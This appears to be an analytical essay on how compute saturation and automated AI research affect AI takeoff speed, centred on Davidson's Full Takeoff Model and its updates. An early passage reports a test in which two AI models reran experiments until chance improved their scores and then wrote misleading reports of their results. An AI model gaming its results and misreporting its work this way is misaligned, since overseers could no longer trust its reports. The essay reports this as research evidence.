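Controlled tests show smaller gains. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two models and didn't measure the gain over working without AI, and the task had a clear numerical goal.

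AI does much worse when it works alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each. The models had to invent a method for improving a trained model, and it had to match a method that humans had recently invented and the models hadn't seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

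Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports of their results. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still didn't match it, which suggests that AI has difficulty both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

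These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to try and check the results. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also lists creativity and judgement as current weaknesses, and says compute might become a bottleneck once AI overcomes them.

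OpenAI's experience is also consistent with both inputs contributing. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent and more compute. Automated research has so far sped up while compute was growing quickly, so nobody has yet observed what it achieves when compute grows more slowly.

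### How much would saturation still matter?

In the earlier illustration, physical compute adds 0.65 OOMs a year before saturation and 0.20 afterwards. Algorithms add another 0.50 a year before saturation, so total growth before saturation is 1.15. If AI doubles that total to 2.30 without changing compute growth, algorithms must add 1.65. The next table compares the effect of saturation on a three-OOM gap with and without this speed-up.

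| Does AI speed up research? | What happens to algorithms after saturation | Years to cross the gap before saturation | Years to cross it after | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | They improve as fast as before | 2.6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| No | They slow in proportion to compute | 2.6 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Yes | They improve as fast as before | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Yes | They slow in proportion to compute | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

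If AI researchers can fully make up for the missing compute (third row), saturation lengthens takeoff by only a quarter, or about four months. But saturation more than triples takeoff time if progress still depends on compute growth (fourth row), just as it does without automation.

Whitfill and colleagues' extended equation gives some reason to expect the fourth row when automated research can't sustain itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of AI researchers grows with both algorithmic efficiency and the number of operations available to run them. Then the number of AI researchers grows at g(A) + g(C), where C is physical compute, and experiments grow at g(C). With α as the weight of researchers, the steady state becomes:

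> g(A) = (λ/β) × g(C) ÷ (1 – α × λ/β)

With α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast as physical compute grows, or 1.70 OOMs a year before saturation and 0.52 after it. Automation here multiplies the effect of compute growth rather than replacing it. It also removes the growth that came from hiring more people, which didn't depend on chips.

Algorithmic progress takes time to slow to the lower rate, so a takeoff that began right at saturation would be faster than the fourth row implies, taking about 2.7 years if λ is 1.

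If α × λ/β is above one, the formula no longer gives a steady state, because software progress sustains itself. Saturation then slows takeoff only until this feedback starts. Suppose it starts after developers have crossed one OOM of the gap. Without a speed-up, that first OOM takes 0.9 years before saturation and 1.4 to 2.8 years after it, depending on how much algorithmic progress slows. Saturation would therefore lengthen takeoff by six months to two years, even if the whole gap were very wide.

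The feedback might also begin before takeoff. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, because the research is digital and has clear measures of success, and automating it gives them a large competitive advantage. In that case, saturation could delay the start of takeoff without slowing takeoff once it begins.

A high training requirement could even make takeoff faster. If the feedback loop starts later, it will have more chips to start with, and ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. AI would still arrive later, but the last stretch to full automation might be quicker than if AI had needed less compute.

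## How large is the effect in models of the whole takeoff?

The best-known simulation of investment, saturation and automated research acting together is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Its median takeoff lasts about three years. Takeoff is shorter when full automation needs less compute, but saturation explains only part of that difference.

### How the Full Takeoff Model works

Davidson designed the model and Epoch AI programmed it. Readers can enter their own assumptions on a website that Epoch AI introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three equations, one each for the production of goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, except that the software research equation uses the compute available for experiments in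 place of physical capital.

The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Work out which tasks AI can perform at that level, and whether the world has enough chips to replace everyone who does them.
3. Move the displaced workers to the remaining tasks, and recalculate the output of the economy and of research.
4. Use that output to update the number of chips, their price-performance and the algorithms.

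If AI automates a share x of tasks, and physical capital doesn't get in the way, output rises by a factor between these limits:

> 1 ÷ (1 – x) and 1 ÷ (1 – x)³

The lower limit applies if AI only produces as much as people did at those tasks, and the upper limit applies if the world can run unlimited AIs on them. The exponent of three comes from Davidson's guess about how severely the remaining human tasks limit total output. Automating half of all tasks therefore raises output twofold to eightfold, and automating three quarters raises it fourfold to 64-fold.

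The model represents saturation by capping the largest training run's share of the world's computation at about 10%. Once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and that share rises quickly to the cap. After that, spending on the run grows only as fast as spending on chips.

Automation loosens this limit a little by making the economy grow faster. If world growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. Davidson considers this conservative in the *Takeoff speeds report*, because companies would probably use AI to expand chip production before most other industries.

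### From eight years to three

Davidson's toy model gave a takeoff of eight years. The estimate changes a good deal as he adds more detail:

| Model | Takeoff time in years |
|---|---|
| Toy model | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | 12–14 |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | 5 |
| Random assumptions, which favour smaller compute gaps | 4 |
| The same, with AI research easier to automate than other work | 3 |

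The simulation includes bottlenecks that the toy model ignores, so takeoff at first gets longer. Automation then cuts it by more than half.

To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. It rejected draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median compute gap from four orders of magnitude to 3.3.

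The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates how much this speeds up AI research. If AI has automated 20% of AI research when takeoff begins, research runs about 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI, and if AI has automated 40%, about 1.8 times as fast.

Davidson ran the analysis twice, once with a median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and once with 10³¹ FLOP, both using 2020 algorithms. The table gives takeoff times in years for all cognitive tasks and for AI research alone, which here includes chip research.

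| Percentile | All tasks, 10³⁶ | All tasks, 10³¹ | AI research, 10³⁶ | AI research, 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |

These figures leave out simulations that don't reach full automation by 2100. With the higher requirement, 89% of simulations reach it by then, according to Epoch AI's *Monte Carlo analysis*. The median date of full automation is 2043 with the higher requirement and 2033 with the lower one. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median takeoff of 3.6 years, presumably because it uses a different version of the assumptions.

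A lower requirement also makes an abrupt economic change more likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. This happens in 74% of the 10³⁶ simulations and 49% of the 10³¹ simulations.

Davidson's personal odds, which assume that full automation arrives by 2100, show a similar shift:

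| Chance that takeoff lasts | Median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Interpolating between the simulation's percentiles gives about a 15% chance of a takeoff under one year with the higher requirement, and just over 30% with the lower one. Davidson's own odds are higher because he allows for sudden jumps in capability, which the simulation can't represent. The lower requirement adds roughly 15 percentage points to both the simulation's odds and his own.

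### Why easy AI isn't always fastest

The *Takeoff speeds report* also compares scenarios with short, medium and long timelines, each with and without the effects of AI automation. Times are again in years.

| Scenario | All tasks, with automation | All tasks, without | AI research, with automation | AI research, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Medium | 5.0 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
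| Long | 15.7 | 63.6 | 18.0 | 56.8 |

The short scenario has the fastest takeoff with automation, as expected from the saturation argument, but without automation its takeoff lasts 2.5 years longer than the medium scenario's.

The most likely reason is a shortage of chips for running AIs. Full automation requires enough AIs to replace every worker. If the training requirement is low, developers meet it early, when the world has fewer chips and less efficient algorithms. Davidson calculates that the world could run about ten trillion human-level AIs by the time someone completes a training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP. If that number falls in proportion to the training requirement, it would be ten billion at 10³³ and 100 million at 10³¹. More than three billion people work, so 100 million AIs couldn't replace them all unless AI that is easier to train also needed much less compute to run.

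The results for AI research fit this explanation. Far fewer people work in research than in the whole economy, so replacing them takes far fewer chips. On research tasks, the short scenario has the fastest takeoff even without automation, at 8.8 years compared with 12.5.

This evidence is indirect, and Davidson says compute for running AIs is rarely a bottleneck in the model. Ten billion AIs would seem to be plenty if the short scenario assumes a requirement of around 10³³. But the last tasks are especially hard to automate fully, because AI must replace everyone doing them, including workers displaced from other tasks. Automation quickly ends any compute shortage by improving chips and algorithms, which would explain why it shortens the short scenario 4.5-fold for all tasks but only twofold for research.

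The larger stock of chips in a late takeoff partly offsets the slower growth in compute. Developers could also use those chips to run AI for longer on each problem instead of training a larger model. Davidson estimates that this might reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and bring full automation forward by about five years in his central case.

### How much of the difference is due to saturation?

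None of these comparisons isolates the effect of saturation, because the compute gap changes along with the training requirement. When Davidson compares his forecasts with Bio Anchors, he pairs requirements of 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ FLOP with gaps of three, four and six orders of magnitude. The short, medium and long scenarios probably use similar pairs. The random simulations also link the two.

Median takeoff is 1.7 times as long in the Monte Carlo simulations with the higher requirement, and the gap may explain about half of that difference. Davidson expects a gap of two to three OOMs when the requirement is 10³⁰. If the median gap is 2.5 OOMs in the 10³¹ simulations and 3.3 in those with the higher requirement, the gap accounts for a factor of 1.3. Everything that affects speed, including saturation, would account for the remaining factor of 1.3.

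The difference that saturation could explain is even smaller for takeoff in AI research. With the higher requirement, the median takeoff is only 1.16 times as long, and the fastest tenth of takeoffs are slightly shorter. If easy AI narrows the gap as much for research as for other work, the average speed across it is no higher than with the higher requirement. An early takeoff has extra headroom, but having fewer chips to run AI researchers apparently offsets this.

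A clean test would fix the gap at four orders of magnitude, vary only the training requirement, and then repeat the runs without the limit on the largest run's share of computation. Otherwise, the effect of saturation couldn't be separated from the effects of the number of chips available and of slower hardware progress in late takeoffs.

Davidson has published something close to the first half of this test. He moved each parameter between its conservative and aggressive values while holding the others fixed, and ranked them by their effect on takeoff speed:

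1. The training requirement
2. The compute gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel
4. The returns to software research

The training requirement therefore has a large effect even when the gap stays the same. But its plausible range is also extremely wide, and the ranking doesn't show how much of the effect comes from saturation. A reviewer of Davidson's draft thought the gap was the most important parameter, according to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*.

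A simple calculation can isolate saturation. Suppose the gap is four OOMs, and the share of tasks that AI has automated rises steadily from 20% to 100% as developers cross it. Without automation, effective compute would grow by 0.4 OOMs a year after saturation, as in the toy model. Automation multiplies this, and a rising share of the world's chips adds 0.3 OOMs a year while there is headroom:

> growth = 0.4 ÷ (1 – share of tasks automated) + 0.3 while headroom lasts

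| | Years without automation | Years with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff begins with one OOM of headroom | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Takeoff begins after saturation | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Difference | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Automation makes the post-saturation takeoff 2.5 times as fast, matching Davidson's estimate of its effect in the full model. Saturation then lengthens takeoff by about 13 months, or 38%. More headroom wouldn't increase the effect, because developers cross the gap before they use up the one OOM of headroom. Automation therefore halves the largest possible effect of saturation, from 75% in the toy model to 38%.

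This calculation assumes that automation speeds up progress in chips and algorithms equally, and that algorithmic progress doesn't slow when compute growth does. If it did slow, saturation would matter more.

The effect is smaller with automation because the rising share of chips helps mostly at the start. The next table shows how quickly hardware and software improve in the 10³⁶ simulations as full automation approaches. Adding the two medians gives only a rough total.

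| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar, in years | Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, in years | OOMs per year from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

An extra 0.3 OOMs a year would more than double this growth five years before full automation. It would add 60% two years before, and only 12% in the last year.

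Saturation shifts the median takeoff time moderately, but it could remove many of the takeoffs that happen within a year. A rising share of chips "plays a central role" in takeoffs that fast, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If the gap were two OOMs and developers could raise the largest run's share tenfold in a year, the formula above would give a takeoff of 11 months. After saturation, the same takeoff would take two years.

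### Criticisms of the model

The model's most serious weakness for judging saturation is that it doesn't represent companies' reasons for investing. When a commenter asked how automation would affect profits, Davidson conceded this was "a significant weakness of the report". In the model, investment accelerates when AI can automate 6% of tasks, whether or not anyone is making money. The model therefore can't simulate a crash in AI spending, or a lab that runs out of cash before its revenue arrives.

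The model may also rule out some slow takeoffs. Davidson finds it hard to make takeoff last more than ten years in the model unless full automation needs at least 10³⁸ FLOP. One critic describes a way it could take that long with a much lower requirement, in which AI automates the easy tasks, a shortage of good data delays the rest, and disappointed investors cut spending. The model can't be used to test this scenario because it leaves out both data and investor disappointment.

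The same critic found that a technical shortcut in the model affects when investors wake up. The model uses the compute gap to set the requirements for every level of automation, including levels below 20%, so a wider gap makes the first few percent of tasks easier to automate. When the critic raised the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and left the requirement for 20% unchanged, investors woke up about 2.5 years earlier, even though the only new assumption was that the hardest tasks were harder.

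Rewriting the formula so that it didn't change the early tasks left the wake-up date the same, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson argues in defence that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% level, they are probably also bunched below it. But he admits in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he chose the shape partly for convenience. The model makes the gap from 1% to 20% half as wide as the gap from 20% to 100%, while his best guess is that they are about equal.

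A separate review of the model argues that automation will raise GDP by less than Davidson expects, leaving less money to reinvest. Davidson agrees that the simulated growth rates are too high because the model ignores delays in putting AI to use. AI spending depends only partly on GDP growth, since it can also grow by taking a larger share of GDP.

The review also argues that adding researchers leads to more duplicated work than the model assumes, which could delay full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried other settings found a delay of only two or three years. Others replied that a tool that makes each researcher faster shouldn't cause the same duplication as hiring more researchers. This objection is fair, but if progress depends on large experiments, faster researchers would still have to wait for them.

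The model also counts all of the world's computation together, without distinguishing AI chips from those in phones and PCs, which Davidson calls a weakness. It therefore can't represent AI chips taking factory capacity from other products, or the slowdown when there is no more capacity to take.

Davidson's personal forecast adjusts for some of the model's other limits. He expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulations, because companies need time to gather data, deploy AI and move people to new work. He also adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year, mostly because capability might jump suddenly. The median stays at about three years, but very short and very long takeoffs become more likely.

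### Does full automation come before the slowdown?

In Davidson's central case, the whole takeoff happens after saturation. With the interactive model's original settings, the largest training run's share of the world's computation reaches its 10% limit in about 2029. Partial automation follows in about 2036 and full automation in about 2040. The takeoff still takes only about four years because automated research makes up for the slower growth in spending.

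Those settings, which have effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, are now badly out of date. A 2025 update of the model used 12-fold growth instead, combining fourfold growth in physical compute with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. This change alone brought full automation forward from 2040 to late 2034.

The update also reduced the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Its author guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked out the requirement for full automation from that. The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The informed guess of 2.5% therefore matters about as much as the measured growth in compute.

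The author then added a slowdown, because continuing the old trend beyond about 2030 would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The three resulting scenarios make very different assumptions:

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of physical compute | 4-fold a year, with no slowdown | falls from 4-fold to 2.5-fold by 2030 | falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold by the early 2030s |
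| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year, with no slowdown | falls from 3-fold to 2.25-fold by the early 2030s | 1.5-fold a year throughout |
| Compute gap between about 1% and 100% automation | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| AI can do all AI research | end of 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2036 |

In the central scenario, growth in effective compute eventually falls from 1.1 OOMs a year to 0.75, a factor of about 1.4. But most of the fall comes too late to matter. AI can do 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of it by the end of 2028, about two years before spending reaches its assumed limit. In the conservative scenario, full automation comes several years after growth slows. That scenario also has a wider gap and slower algorithmic progress, so comparing it with the central one doesn't isolate the effect of saturation either.

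One test in the update changes only spending. When the share of world output spent on chips grows by 40% a year after the wake-up instead of 19%, takeoff is only about four months faster. This small effect is plausible for a takeoff that lasts only a few years, because most of the acceleration comes from automated research.

Events since then fit the central scenario best. AI can't yet do open-ended research alone, so the aggressive scenario has almost certainly failed. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic's estimate of 26% for August is consistent with that, though it measures what AI did at one company rather than what it could do. Physical compute has grown faster than the central scenario assumed, since the compute used in training runs has kept growing about fivefold a year.

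| Model | When compute growth slows | 20% automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, original settings | about 2029 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 2025 update, central scenario (AI research) | gradually from 2025, with a limit on spending around 2030 | 2026 | 2028 |
| 2025 update, conservative scenario (AI research) | by the early 2030s | – | about 2036 |

Current trends in spending, chips and power suggest that growth will slow in about 2028 or 2029. If the central scenario is right, AI research will be fully automated just as that happens, and saturation will hardly affect the takeoff. If everything in the scenario happens two years later, nearly all of the takeoff will come after growth has slowed. By the simple calculation above, a two-year takeoff would then last up to nine months longer.
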